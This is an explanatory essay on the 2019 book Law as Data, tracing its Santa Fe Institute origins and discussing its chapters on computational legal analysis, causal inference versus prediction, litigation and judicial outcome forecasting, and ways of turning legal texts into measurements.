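# Law as Data (SFI Press, 2019), edited by Michael Livermore and Daniel Rockmore

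## The book's origin and the idea of law as data

*Law as Data: Computation, Text, and the Future of Legal Analysis* is a collection of essays on the statistical study of legal texts. Its editors are Michael Livermore, a professor of law at the University of Virginia, and Daniel Rockmore, a professor of mathematics and computer science at Dartmouth College. SFI Press, the publishing arm of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, published the 526-page paperback on 30 May 2019 and also offers the book as a free PDF. The publisher's announcement, *‘Law as Data’ explores radical leap for legal analysis*, lists the intended readers as legal scholars, political scientists, economists, computer scientists and people in the digital humanities.

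The contributors count, compare and model the words in court opinions, hearing transcripts, public comments on regulations and other legal documents. On its page for *Law as Data*, SFI Press calls the field "computational legal analysis" and defines it by its use of legal texts as data.

Digitisation made this possible in two steps. In *The Lawyer in Your Computer*, a UVA Law podcast episode, Livermore dates the first to roughly the 1970s and 1980s, when legal materials moved from printed volumes into databases that lawyers could search. This mostly made documents easier to find. Over the following decades, computer scientists, linguists and mathematicians worked out what else they could do with the files. One of the simplest methods replaces a document with a count of each word in it. Livermore concedes that a person would understand a document better by reading it than from its word counts,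 but nobody can read 100,000 documents.

### The Santa Fe meetings

An early step towards the book was a meeting on 11 March 2016 that was concerned more with software than with statistics. The Santa Fe Institute held it with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics. The institute's announcement, *Computational Law* (2016), opens with the size of the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes: about 67,000 sections with more than 92,000 references in their text. The organisers wanted to discuss "the mechanization of legal reasoning", meaning computer systems that could, for example, check whether a company complies with a regulation. In another description of the meeting, the institute put more emphasis on how laws originate, spread and change, and said the participants would plan a new programme on the subject.

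Within the year, at a 2016 symposium with the theme "Law OS", the institute's president, David Krakauer, announced that programme, four years of research on complexity and the law. Andrew Feldstein, an investment manager with a law degree and a trustee of the institute, paid for it. The theme compares laws to an operating system, the software that coordinates a computer's other programs. The institute's account, *LawOS* (2016), traces the programme to the March meeting, to a paper by Rockmore, Krakauer and the law professor Tom Ginsburg on the evolution of national constitutions, and to conversations that included Livermore. Both future editors spoke at the symposium. The Santa Fe Institute's *Annual ACtioN and Board of Trustees Symposium* page lists Rockmore and Ginsburg on constitutions and Livermore on computational law.

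The institute had held a still earlier meeting on law and big data, on 2 June, probably in 2014. The agenda, *Law and the Justice System in the Era of Big Data*, included a talk on patterns in the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Neither Livermore nor Rockmore spoke at the meeting, and its connection to the book is weak, resting on a 2014 study of the same court listed in the bibliography of their opening chapter.

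The book came out of a working group called "Computational Study of the Law", whose invitation-only meeting on 11–14 December 2017 was the first of what the Santa Fe Institute now called the Feldstein Program on Law, History, and Regulation. Livermore told the institute that he wanted to "coalesce the work that's been done" in the field. By then he and Rockmore had collaborated for years on projects that included a search engine for recommending related legal documents. In its summary of the meeting, the institute set the group the task of assembling a "standard package" of concepts, methods and data that researchers from several disciplines could share, and promised a volume for its new press. The summary concerns "large-scale text-as-data techniques" and does not mention automated legal reasoning, which had been prominent in March 2016. The editors would later define their subject partly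 by contrast with that older project.

### What the book contains

The editors arranged the 17 chapters in four parts. "Frameworks" (chapters 1–4) covers method. It opens with an essay by the editors, and the other chapters discuss machine learning, text as observational data, and the place of prediction in research, including a dispute over when such work can support causal claims. "Investigation" (chapters 5–9) contains studies of particular institutions: writing style on the US Supreme Court, votes in legislatures, writing style and legal traditions at the European Court of Justice, parole hearings in California, and public comments to regulators.

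"Exploration" (chapters 10–15) covers a wider range of topics. Its authors try to predict the outcomes of lawsuits, place judicial opinions in a mathematical space according to their language, map the cross-references inside civil codes, and study attorneys' voices, judges' ideology and the clarity of trial court opinions. This part overlaps in subject with the previous one, since both have a chapter on the Supreme Court. "Conjecture" (chapters 16–17) contains two forward-looking essays, one by Daniel Chen on machine learning and the rule of law and one by the editors on how to test a machine that searches for law.

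Newswise, a press-release service, described the contributors as law scholars, machine learning experts and social scientists. Twelve chapters have more than one author. The study of Supreme Court style has five authors, including both editors.

### Reading at a distance

The editors' introduction is titled "From Analogue to Digital Legal Scholarship". In chapter 1, *Distant Reading the Law*, Livermore and Rockmore explain how they think the change of medium affects scholarship. They begin from the premise that law "is a textual enterprise". Legislatures, agencies and judges make law by writing, so anyone who studies law has to deal with what they wrote. For hundreds of years that meant reading books. Scholars now have very large digital corpora (defined collections of texts prepared for analysis), which make possible what the editors call a new form of reading, one that relies on mathematics.

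Livermore and Rockmore take the term "distant reading" from the literary scholar Franco Moretti, who coined it for the use of quantitative tools on literature. A distant reader studies what happened to thousands of novels over a century and accepts that most of them will go unread, whereas a close reader may spend a chapter on one paragraph of one novel. Livermore and Rockmore see legal texts as one of many kinds of cultural objects in digital form, along with online-only magazines, scanned paper documents and even virtual reconstructions of ancient Rome. Researchers can apply statistics to such objects to study questions that only qualitative methods could reach before.

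The editors also distinguish two uses of the technique. The more familiar use is organising and retrieving documents, as search engines do. The other is tracing broad trends across a whole collection over time, and most of the book's empirical chapters are closer to this second use.

The shift from analogue to digital explains why counting words in every Supreme Court opinion, once very laborious, is now easy. It gives no reason to think that the counts measure anything a lawyer would care about. Researchers have to show that study by study, and the editors said in 2019 that nobody could know how the new methods would change the understanding of law.

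### Data, code and the research assistant

In their survey *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, Chau and Livermore (2024) describe law as data as the translation of legal texts into machine-readable data, which researchers then analyse quantitatively to learn about "the content, causes, or consequences of legal decisions". Law as code is the attempt to restate legal rules as instructions a computer can execute. Chau and Livermore credit the distinction to the 2019 book.

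Law-as-code and law-as-data projects can start from the same statute but produce different kinds of results. A law-as-code system applies the law to facts about a person and returns an answer for them, as tax preparation software does. Law as code can also be used to check the law itself. Lawsky (2018) proposed translating the US federal tax code into a formal logic, partly because the translation can expose drafting errors and ambiguities. A law-as-data study produces a finding about a body of texts, for instance that opinions on some subject have grown longer.

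Chau and Livermore think a difference over the nature of law underlies the contrast between law as code and law as data. Law as code fits with formalism, the view that legal rules are abstract principles which officials can apply neutrally and with determinate results. Researchers who treat law as data study it as a social phenomenon with causes and effects, and they need no view on whether legal questions have correct answers. Chau and Livermore acknowledge that the contrast is a matter of degree. Most formalists accept that no real legal system is complete and clear, and even committed sceptics accept that some rules are plain enough to constrain a judge.

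Law as data also differs from doctrinal reading, the ordinary work of lawyers and most legal academics. A doctrinal scholar reads a decision to establish what the law requires, and one sentence from a high court may settle the question. In a word count, that sentence has no more weight than any other of the same length. The researcher can cover more texts this way but loses information about their authority and context, and often about word order.

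Law as data is harder to distinguish from hand-coding. Social scientists were turning cases into data long before they had software for analysing text. They hired research assistants to read each decision and record who won, which statute was at issue, and whether the outcome was liberal or conservative. Chau and Livermore treat this as the traditional way of converting law to data, and object that it is slow and expensive and that the coders can be unreliable or biased. In *Case Vectors*, their chapter of the book, Ash and Chen (2019) add that it forces coders to make subjective and simplifying decisions.

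Software still leaves some work for research assistants. In machine learning, a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. There are two main forms. An unsupervised method looks for patterns in unlabeled texts, for example by grouping documents that share vocabulary. A supervised method needs labeled examples, and very often a person labeled them by hand. Livermore's example on the podcast comes from lawsuits in which one side hands over an enormous number of documents. Lawyers label a sample as relevant or irrelevant, an algorithm learns from the sample and sorts the rest, and a team of twenty shrinks to five. Those five still code documents by hand, and their mistakes carry over into the algorithm.

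### "Good character", both ways

The standard early example of law as code is a 1986 project in which Marek Sergot and colleagues modelled part of the British Nationality Act, the statute that governs UK citizenship. Chau and Livermore use it to show the approach's appeal and its limits. Much of the Act consists of conditions, which a programmer can write as nested if-then statements. Much simplified, one might read: if the applicant has lived in the country for the required period, holds the right immigration status, and is of good character, then the applicant qualifies.

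A computer can test the first two conditions against dates and documents, but officials have discretion in judging "good character". Two officials may therefore reach different conclusions about the same applicant, and the phrase's meaning may change as courts decide cases. Chau and Livermore conclude that there may be no single authoritative interpretation to encode, only a range that varies with the place, the official and the year. The programmer can have the system ask a human whether the applicant is of good character, but then the human makes the difficult judgment.

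A law-as-data researcher would start from the variation. Suppose, in an invented example, that the researcher collects 5,000 written decisions on citizenship applications from a ten-year period and extracts every passage containing the phrase. For each decision, the researcher records the year, office and result, then looks at which facts tend to appear alongside a refusal. The researcher might find that officials refused 20 per cent of applicants with an old driving conviction in the first five years and 50 per cent in the last five.

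That would be worth knowing, and no amount of work on the if-then version could have revealed it. But it wouldn't show whether an old driving conviction *ought* to count against good character, or why the rate rose. Officials may have become stricter, or later applicants may have had worse records in other respects. And if officials wrote down their reasons only when they refused, the corpus would contain few grants for comparison, and the percentages would mean very little.

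The approaches can also be combined. Chau and Livermore describe a project by Zufall and colleagues, who broke the EU's framework decision on hate speech into yes-or-no questions, had people use those questions to label a set of texts, and trained a classifier on the labels. For the Nationality Act, Chau and Livermore suggest keeping the if-then structure and using a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, to apply the vague term "good character". The model would read a description of the applicant and predict what a human official would decide. Where officials disagree, it could give the majority's answer. This fills the gap in the program, but the model estimates what most officials would say, whereas the legal test is whether the applicant is of good character. Chau and Livermore call for extensive testing and think that fair procedure may require human review.

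### Plan's objection

Audrey Plan, a legal scholar at University College Dublin, thinks the whole discussion of law as data defines data too narrowly. In *Taking Law Seriously*, Plan (2024) cites the 2019 book as an example of work that reduces law as data to large-scale quantitative processing. She calls this "computational data" and contrasts it with "research data", a broader notion from the social sciences. In this broader sense, a datum is any piece of reality that helps a researcher understand something, whether or not an algorithm can process it. A single court ruling could supply many data, such as its full text, its topic, the precedents it cites, the legal standard it applies and its outcome. Researchers need legal knowledge to interpret the ruling and social science expertise to decide which of these data suit the study.

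Her complaint is partly about the word "data." The editors can fairly reply that they were naming a field by its method, and that they are free to define "data" in that name as text that a computer can process. Most of her article, though, concerns difficulties that arise under either definition.

One is conceptualisation, or deciding what a legal concept means before measuring it. Plan's example is "judicial dialogue", the exchange of ideas between courts. One scholar measures it by counting how often international courts cite each other. Others also include face-to-face exchanges between judges. Some treat the convergence of two courts' case law as part of the dialogue, and others as a result of it. Each choice is defensible, but the differences make the findings hard to combine.

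Coding, the assignment of texts to categories, causes trouble even when everyone accepts the concept. Plan describes a dispute over the European Court of Human Rights. Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten wanted to know whether the court was "walking back" its protection of rights, and had assistants look for separate opinions in which judges accused the majority of abandoning or narrowing earlier case law. They found that such opinions had become more common since 1999. On some of the coding questions, the assistants agreed only 77 per cent of the time, and Helfer and Voeten recoded the disputed cases. Three other scholars, Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas, then coded the opinions again under stricter rules and disagreed with the original results, and in several instances with one another. Helfer and Voeten had counted one six-page dissent, in *Van der Heijden v. The Netherlands*, as a yes,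 but one of the three answered no, another leaned towards no and the third leaned towards yes.

The coders were all human, and a program that counts words would give the same count whoever ran it. But somebody would still have to decide which words show that a court is walking back rights, and the five professors disagreed on that conceptual question. The problem is more direct with supervised learning, because a model trained on labels like these would learn from whichever coder's answers it received. The editors' approach can therefore improve reliability, in the sense of getting the same result twice, but it does not answer Plan's objection about whether the result captures the legal concept. Chau and Livermore accept much of this when they write that sophisticated tools will not make up for badly structured questions or faulty data.

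Plan's last warning is that scholars may apply data-driven methods to questions they don't suit. Some law, including much of customary international law, is unwritten, so there is no complete set of texts to collect. Other questions are normative, and no amount of data will settle what "intent" should mean in the definition of genocide. The editors have little reason to disagree. The summary of their 2017 working group called the data-driven approach "complementary" to theoretical and philosophical work on law. They also have little basis for claiming that the approach supplies right answers to legal questions, since it makes no assumption about whether such answers exist.

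She also worries that researchers will study whatever is easy to download, a concern the editors do not answer in their framing. The EU's Court of Justice publishes its rulings as web pages with detailed information attached, so a simple program can gather them. The court of the Economic Community of West African States posts scanned documents, which a researcher must first convert into text one by one, and for some rulings its database gives only the year. A scholar who has limited time and must show results for a grant will tend to choose the first court. The book shows the same tendency. Livermore said on the podcast that he and his co-authors have digital copies of every US Supreme Court opinion. That court is the named subject of two chapters, and no chapter title names a jurisdiction outside the United States.

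## Causal explanation and prediction

Chapters 2 to 4 of *Law as Data*, in the part on method, contain a disagreement about what researchers should estimate once they have a clean corpus. Most of the contributors worry about how a study of legal data can establish causes. But Allen Riddell, an information scientist at Indiana University, thinks researchers who study past events often do better to compare how well rival models predict.

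### A missing comparison and a held-out set

Causal inference means estimating what difference an intervention made. Dumas and Frankenreiter explain in *Text as Observational Data* that this is hard because the researcher wants to compare what happened after the intervention with what would have happened without it. The second outcome, called the counterfactual, cannot be observed because it never happened.

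Suppose that 60 of 100 tenants with lawyers avoid eviction, compared with 40 of 100 tenants without lawyers. Lawyers choose their clients, so some of this gap of 20 percentage points may arise because they took the stronger cases. If 55 of the represented tenants would have kept their homes anyway, the lawyers made a difference of only 5 points. Nobody can observe how many would have done so, but if a court assigned lawyers by lottery, the two groups would be alike on average, and the results for tenants without lawyers would show roughly how the represented tenants would have fared without them.

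Out-of-sample prediction needs no counterfactual. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 decided eviction cases, builds a model on 800 of them and tests it on the remaining 200. The model predicts 760 of the 800 correctly, and 150 of the 200. The first figure, 95 per cent, partly reflects quirks of the cases used to build the model. The second, 75 per cent, is the out-of-sample accuracy, but even that can make the model look more useful than it is. If tenants lost 140 of the 200 test cases, predicting a loss in every case would be 70 per cent accurate.

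The model could use the presence of a lawyer to predict outcomes well, whether lawyers improve the chance of winning or only choose cases that are already likely to win. In *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, Charlotte Alexander (2023), a co-author of the book's chapter 10, explains that when commercial software relies on a lawyer's name, its predictions may reflect that lawyer's skill at turning down weak cases. A client who hires the lawyer because of an accurate forecast may therefore gain nothing.

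### Design before analysis

Copus, Hübert and Laqueur, in *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Credibility Revolution in Empirical Legal Studies*, begin with a change in how social scientists look for causes. Before this "credibility revolution", researchers typically took observational data (records of events that nobody had arranged as an experiment), adjusted statistically for confounders, and interpreted the result as a causal effect. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as the strength of a tenant's case does in the example above. Because researchers can adjust only for what is recorded in the data, they shifted to dealing with confounders in advance, by running an experiment or by finding a situation in which something close to chance determined who received the treatment.

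Copus and colleagues place machine learning on the older side of this divide. It is a powerful tool of statistical analysis, but it "does nothing to address the problem of omitted variable bias". Adding a thousand variables won't help if the strength of the tenant's case is not among them. They conclude, quoting the statistician Donald Rubin, that "design trumps analysis".

They note growing doubts about the reliability of design-based research too, and suggest that scholars might aim for agreement between several imperfect methods. Some questions need answers before a good experiment is available. Machine learning can also improve a well-designed study by making its estimates less variable and showing how an effect differs between groups. And some policy problems are prediction problems, such as forecasting which offenders will reoffend.

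But Copus and colleagues think prediction also needs careful design, and they name bad input data, selective labels and Campbell's law as threats to it.

Bad input data ("garbage in, garbage out") is common in law. Alexander cites a study that used different research products to count one Texas federal judge's summary judgment opinions (which can decide a case without a trial) in patent cases. The counts ranged from nine to 32. She also criticises studies that predict a ruling from the court's own description of the facts. Judges and their clerks often write that description already knowing who will win, so it's no surprise that it predicts the result. McBride observes in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that systems for predicting judgments can score above 90 per cent, but those with an appropriate experimental set-up typically score lower.

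The problem of selective labels arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. When a bail judge releases some defendants and jails the rest, the records show whether the released defendants committed new crimes, but not what the jailed ones would have done if released. Predicting risk for all defendants therefore involves a counterfactual, although it looks like a pure prediction problem. Suppose two men have the same charge and criminal record, and the judge jails one of them because he threatened a witness in the corridor. If the data contain only charges and records, a model trained on released defendants will rate both men as equally safe. The model will also look accurate, because it can be tested only on released defendants.

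Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that once a number affects decisions, people have a reason to distort it. For example, a parole board might adopt a risk score that rates prisoners as safer if they have completed an anger management course, because past graduates seldom reoffended. Those graduates volunteered when the course did not affect their release. Once it brings release closer, nearly everyone enrols, and completing it becomes a much weaker sign of low risk, even if the model passed every test on old cases.

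### From interventions to texts

Dumas and Frankenreiter apply the counterfactual problem to the study of legal texts. They point out that much quantitative work is causal even when researchers avoid the word. For instance, a study that compares how different judges vote in effect estimates the effect of having a person with a certain background involved in the case. The researcher therefore needs some idea of how the same case would have gone before a different judge. Court opinions and most other legal texts are observational data, so drawing findings from them requires the same explicit reasoning about what would otherwise have happened.

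Suppose a researcher finds that judges who used to be prosecutors write opinions with harsher language about defendants. Their old job may have shaped their style, or they may hear more violent crime cases, and any judge would have written about those defendants in the same terms. Counting words more accurately won't show which explanation is right. If the court assigns cases at random, the comparison is much better, but former prosecutors may still differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as age or party.

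### Riddell's dissent

Riddell begins chapter 4, *Prediction Before Inference*, by claiming that researchers can always compare two probabilistic models of past events by how accurately each predicts events not used to fit it. (He also uses the word "retrodict", since the events have already happened.) He then narrows the dispute to what the statistician Andrew Gelman calls reverse causal inference, where a researcher has noticed a pattern in observational data and wants a credible account of it. For example, a researcher might want to explain why dissents became more common on some court. Riddell thinks that insisting on formal causal models is unhelpful in such cases, and that models which only describe associations are often useful. He exempts people who run field experiments, who he thinks should concern themselves with causal inference.

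Riddell's other premise is that published research is often wrong. Researchers make mistakes, try analyses until one gives a significant result, or invent a hypothesis after seeing the data, and journals prefer positive findings. He puts the rate of false discoveries among social science studies in *Nature* and *Science* at more than 30 per cent. A formally correct causal model does not protect against these problems, so he wants all analyses, including those that claim to have found a cause, to face some check beyond their formal properties.

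That 30 per cent figure comes from an attempt to repeat experiments, the kind of research Riddell exempts from his complaint. It is good evidence that randomisation doesn't cure selective reporting, but weaker evidence for preferring predictive models of observational data, since nobody had compared the two.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we distinguish the questions that call for causal explanation from those that call for prediction. Copus and colleagues accept that prediction is useful for some policy problems and for description, and Riddell accepts causal methods for experiments. A legislature deciding whether to pay for tenants' lawyers needs to know what effect the lawyers would have. A historian choosing between two accounts of how a court's vocabulary developed may only need to know which better fits the unread opinions.

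They do differ over how to explain past events when no experiment or lucky accident is available. Dumas and Frankenreiter would have the researcher spell out the counterfactual anyway, while Riddell would let the researcher compare models by their predictions instead. The eviction example shows the limit of his test. "Lawyers help tenants" and "lawyers pick strong cases" can give identical predictions for held-out cases from the same court, and their predictions would differ only if the court changed how tenants got lawyers. So testing predictions can expose a bad explanation, but it can't always show which of two good ones is right. Riddell is more convincing when he asks that causal studies face such a test as well, because an account of why a court behaves as it does should be some help in predicting cases the researcher has not yet looked at.

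### Which bills reach the floor

Chapter 6, *Predicting Legislative Floor Action*, is a straightforward exercise in prediction by Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, three researchers at FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells information about legislation. They study the US state legislatures, whose members together introduce more than 100,000 pieces of legislation and enact over 30 per cent of them, compared with less than 5 per cent in Congress. A state bill normally has to get through one or more committees before it reaches floor action, the researchers' term for consideration by the full chamber. On average only 41 per cent of bills get that far.

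The same researchers, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, describe their data and method in a companion paper, *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018). They collected about a million bills from the websites of all 50 state legislatures and the District of Columbia, and recorded who sponsored each bill, which committee received it and how successful its sponsors had been with earlier bills. The average bill was about 11,000 words long, much of it procedural language or existing law, so they used only the official title and description, which together averaged 35 words. They trained separate models for each chamber because procedures and politics vary so much. Fewer than 15 per cent of bills reach the floor in New Jersey and Massachusetts, compared with 75 per cent in Colorado and Arkansas.

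They tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation, a variant of the held-out set. The researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. The baseline in the table below always predicts the more common outcome in the state. The right-hand column gives the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen bill that reached the floor above a randomly chosen bill that did not, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

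| Information used | Average accuracy | Probability of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 0.50 |
| Title and description only | 73% | 0.70 |
| Sponsors only | 76% | 0.74 |
| Committee and basic facts about the bill | 81% | 0.80 |
| Sponsors, committee and basic facts | 85% | 0.82 |
| All of these, with title and description | 86% | 0.85 |
| The same, plus events after introduction | 94% | 0.97 |

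The text of the bills contributes little to the predictions. A model using only the words beat the baseline by five points, and adding the words to everything else improved accuracy by only 1.3 points. In several places, including Connecticut, Wyoming and New Jersey, the words-only model did worse than the baseline. Eidelman and colleagues think this suggests that a bill's sponsors and committee often matter more than its subject. That may be right, but 35 words are a small sample of an 11,000-word bill, and they say they would like to use the full text.

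The 94 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. The predictions behind it use votes, amendments and committee decisions up to the moment of floor action, and a bill that has just cleared its committee is already close to reaching the floor. The 86 per cent figure is a better measure of foresight, since those predictions use what is known at or shortly after introduction. Even so, ordinary cross-validation mixes older and newer bills, so a model may learn from bills introduced after the ones it has to predict, which a lobbyist forecasting next year's session can't do.

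Legislators also can't learn from the models how to get a bill passed. Having sponsors from both parties was among the five most useful sponsor-related predictors in Missouri and Virginia, but ranked below 200th in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Legislators may prefer to put their names on bills they expect to pass, so a Missouri senator can't conclude that adding a sponsor from the other party would help a bill.

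### Predicting lawsuits

Chapter 10, *Using Text Analytics to Predict Litigation Outcomes* (Alexander, al Jadda and colleagues), describes a project at Georgia State University's Legal Analytics Lab, which brings together law professors and data scientists from the business school. The project began in spring 2018 as a one-semester job for an Atlanta law firm that represents employees, and continued as research. The chapter presents preliminary results and offers guidance to others who want to predict trial court outcomes in one area of law.

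In her 2023 chapter, Alexander explains how such tools generally work. The developer describes each past case as a set of features, such as the claims, the court, the judge's years of service and how often the lawyers have appeared before that judge. Some features come from databases and others from the text of court documents. A model learns which combinations of features went with which results, and a lawyer who enters the features of a new case receives a forecast with a margin of error.

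She sees a good use for such forecasts. In a 2017 US survey, 71 per cent of low-income households had faced a civil legal problem in the past year, and 86 per cent of those problems received inadequate legal help or none. If a forecast helps a lawyer decide faster whether a case is worth taking, the lawyer can help more people. Some people might manage without a lawyer.

She warns about what would happen if the tools worked perfectly. Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins Emily had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The governing statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided such a case. The judges reasoned by analogy from earlier disputes, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother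 as her son, and held that Elisa had to pay.

Alexander doubts that a prediction tool would have given Emily much chance of winning. A lawyer who relied on it might have turned her away, and the court would never have made the new rule. If enough lawyers did this, courts would see fewer unusual claims, their decisions would become more uniform, and later models would be trained on those decisions. Alexander calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's outputs become its inputs. It also produces selective labels, because a claim that no lawyer brings has no outcome that could correct the model's low estimate of its chances.

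Part of Alexander's case rested on machine learning's weakness at analogy, and that part has quickly become dated. Her worry that lawyers will screen out unusual claims doesn't depend on it. In research from 2014 and 2015, before prediction tools were widely available, she and two colleagues found that employment lawyers were moving away from discrimination claims towards wage claims, which were easier to prove. Some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. Software could reinforce this tendency, or counter it by helping firms find safe cases that pay for risky ones. Alexander treats this as an open empirical question. In the meantime, she proposes that firms not reject clients on the basis of a forecast alone, and that developers give extra weight in training to novel claims that succeeded.

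### Chen on judicial indifference

Daniel Chen, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, wants to apply prediction to judges. In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, he thinks judicial analytics, the use of statistics or machine learning to describe or predict judges' decisions, could make those decisions fairer.

Chen starts from evidence that irrelevant factors influence judges. US asylum judges, for example, are two percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they granted asylum in the previous case. Other studies he cites concern the weather, the time of day and football results. Chen then supposes that such influences matter most when a judge has no strong inclination either way, and are unlikely to change the decision when the facts clearly favor one outcome.

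A model given the features of a case should predict the ruling well when those features strongly dispose the judge towards one result, and badly when they don't. Low predictive accuracy may therefore identify cases of what Chen calls judicial "indifference", in which bias can more easily affect the ruling.

The step from "the model cannot predict this judge" to "the facts do not move this judge" is weak, because a model can use only the facts in its data. Suppose a model uses each applicant's nationality, the date and the court to predict asylum rulings, and is right for 90 per cent of Judge A's and 60 per cent of Judge B's. Judge B may be indifferent to the facts, or may listen carefully to each applicant's testimony, which the data omit, while Judge A decides by nationality. The percentages also depend on how often each judge grants asylum. If Judge A refuses 90 per cent of applicants,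 a model can reach 90 per cent accuracy by predicting refusal every time.

Chen's own work on asylum gives the charitable reading of Judge B some support. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017), which Chen co-wrote, found that highly predictable judges tend to hold fewer hearing sessions before they decide. The paper raises the possibility that these judges make snap or predetermined judgments. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses* describes about half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, who granted about 35 per cent of applications. A model reached 78 per cent accuracy with only the information available when a case opened, and 80 per cent with everything available up to the decision. Always guessing refusal would have been about 65 per cent accurate. Accuracy alone doesn't show which judges to worry about if high predictability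 can be a sign of inattention and low predictability a sign of indifference.

Missing facts can also produce clusters of errors. In one test on asylum cases, 40 per cent of a model's mistakes concerned applicants from Congo in a single year at one city's court. Indifference is unlikely to explain so narrow a cluster. A more likely explanation is something about the war in Congo or how that court responded to it.

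A design of the kind Copus and colleagues recommend would test Chen's idea better. When a court assigns cases at random, each judge receives a similar mix, including similar unrecorded facts. A researcher could then check whether the weather or the previous ruling sways the less predictable judges more than their colleagues. If so, indifference becomes a plausible explanation; otherwise, those judges are probably responding to something missing from the data. Chen allows for this second possibility, since he writes only that low accuracy "may" identify indifference.

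According to UNC School of Law's *Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to a More Equitable Judiciary*, a 2019 summary of his working paper, he also suggested showing judges a model's prediction before they rule, pointing out biases in their earlier decisions, and offering general training. He cited a study in which racial bias fell among basketball referees who had become aware of it.

Pointing out a past bias to judges is safer than giving them a forecast. Rockmore has warned about entrenching bias, and a model trained on past rulings is an obvious way to do it. If judges used to treat one group of defendants too harshly, an accurate model will predict harsh treatment, and a judge who sees the prediction may take it as normal.

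France has restricted this kind of research by law. Article 33 of its justice reform statute of 23 March 2019 provides for free online publication of court decisions, but forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Researchers may still predict outcomes from the facts of cases, or compare courts, without using the judges' identities, so the common press description of the article as a ban on judicial analytics is too broad. But the article has no exception for academic work, and it would clearly prohibit a French version of Chen's comparison between named judges.

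## Turning legal texts into measurements

To compare judges by what they write, which the French statute forbids, a researcher must first turn their opinions into numbers. Every way of doing this loses some information, and any difference between two judges that is lost at this step can't appear in the results. The empirical chapters of *Law as Data* use representations ranging from plain word counts to recordings of lawyers' voices.

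### Word counts and writing style

The simplest way to represent an opinion is to count how often each word appears in it. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, each opinion becomes a list of 20,000 numbers, most of them zero. These counts ignore word order, so "The court did not find the witness credible" and "The witness did not find the court credible" are represented identically.

Researchers who study style often count only function words, such as "the", "of" and "which". These words carry little subject matter, so the style of a tax opinion can be compared with that of a murder opinion. In the 1960s, statisticians used word frequencies to investigate who wrote the disputed Federalist papers, essays from the 1780s supporting the US Constitution. *Style and Substance on the US Supreme Court* (chapter 5, by Carlson, Rockmore and colleagues) uses function words to follow trends in the Court's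 writing. It also uses sentiment analysis, which estimates a writer's attitude from word choice, and examines how the content of the Court's opinions differs from that of the federal appellate courts below it.

Three of the five authors, Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, had already published a longer study of the Court's style, *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2016). It covered every opinion from 1791 to 2008, according to Frost, in *Academic highlight*, and ranked the justices by the "friendliness" of their writing. Carlson and colleagues found a "style of the time", meaning that justices write more like their contemporaries than like justices of distant periods. They also found evidence that individual justices' styles became less consistent as law clerks, the young lawyers who assist them, took on a greater role. That is what one would expect if clerks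 do much of the drafting, though other things about the Court changed over the same years.

Frankenreiter's *Writing Style and Legal Traditions* (Chapter 7) uses a computational approach to examine whether French influence on the European Court of Justice's writing style has faded. The court began with seven judges, six of them from countries with a French legal tradition, and later grew to 28 judges from all the major European legal families. Critics find its judgments cryptic and blame French influence. Defenders reply that judges who decide collectively have to write that way. Word frequencies can show whether the style changed. If it didn't, it is hard to know which explanation is right, because new judges might copy the house style in either case.

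Clarity is harder to measure than style. Feldman, in *Opinion Clarity in State and Federal Trial Courts*, chapter 15, cites several readability formulas, including one from a 1975 US Navy report. That formula, now known as Flesch–Kincaid, estimates the school grade a reader needs:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An opinion with 25 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 13, roughly the first year of university. If the judge cuts every sentence in half, the score falls to about 8. But Feldman also lists incoherence and contradiction among the ways an opinion can be unclear, and an opinion written in short sentences can still have both faults. A readability score therefore measures one part of clarity, and perhaps not the part that matters most to a lawyer trying to work out what the court held.

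### Public comments and parole hearings

A topic model summarizes the word counts so that a person can survey them. The researcher chooses how many topics to look for, and the software finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It then describes each document as a mixture of these groups. A letter about a power plant rule might be 70 per cent from a group containing "coal", "miners" and "jobs", and 30 per cent from a group containing "bills", "rates" and "electricity". The researcher has to read the word lists and name the topics. The mixture is a poor guide to which side a writer takes, since "this rule will destroy jobs" and "this rule will not destroy jobs" produce nearly the same one.

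US federal agencies could use such a tool because the law requires them to invite and consider public comments before they issue most regulations. Controversial proposals attract tens of thousands of comments, and sometimes more than a million. In chapter 9, *Analyzing Public Comments*, Eidelman, Grom and Livermore treat these comments as a largely unused record of how agencies and the public influence each other.

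In a companion article, *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation*, Livermore, Eidelman and Grom (2018) analysed nearly three million comments from the Obama years. They scored how positive each comment's language was and compared the scores with existing measures of agencies' political leanings. Agencies near the political centre tended to receive more positive language than agencies closer to either pole.

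They wisely present this as a correlation, because using positive words is not the same as supporting a rule. "Smog gave my daughter asthma, so please pass this rule" is a supportive comment that uses negative words. An agency that regulates poisons will receive many such comments whatever its politics.

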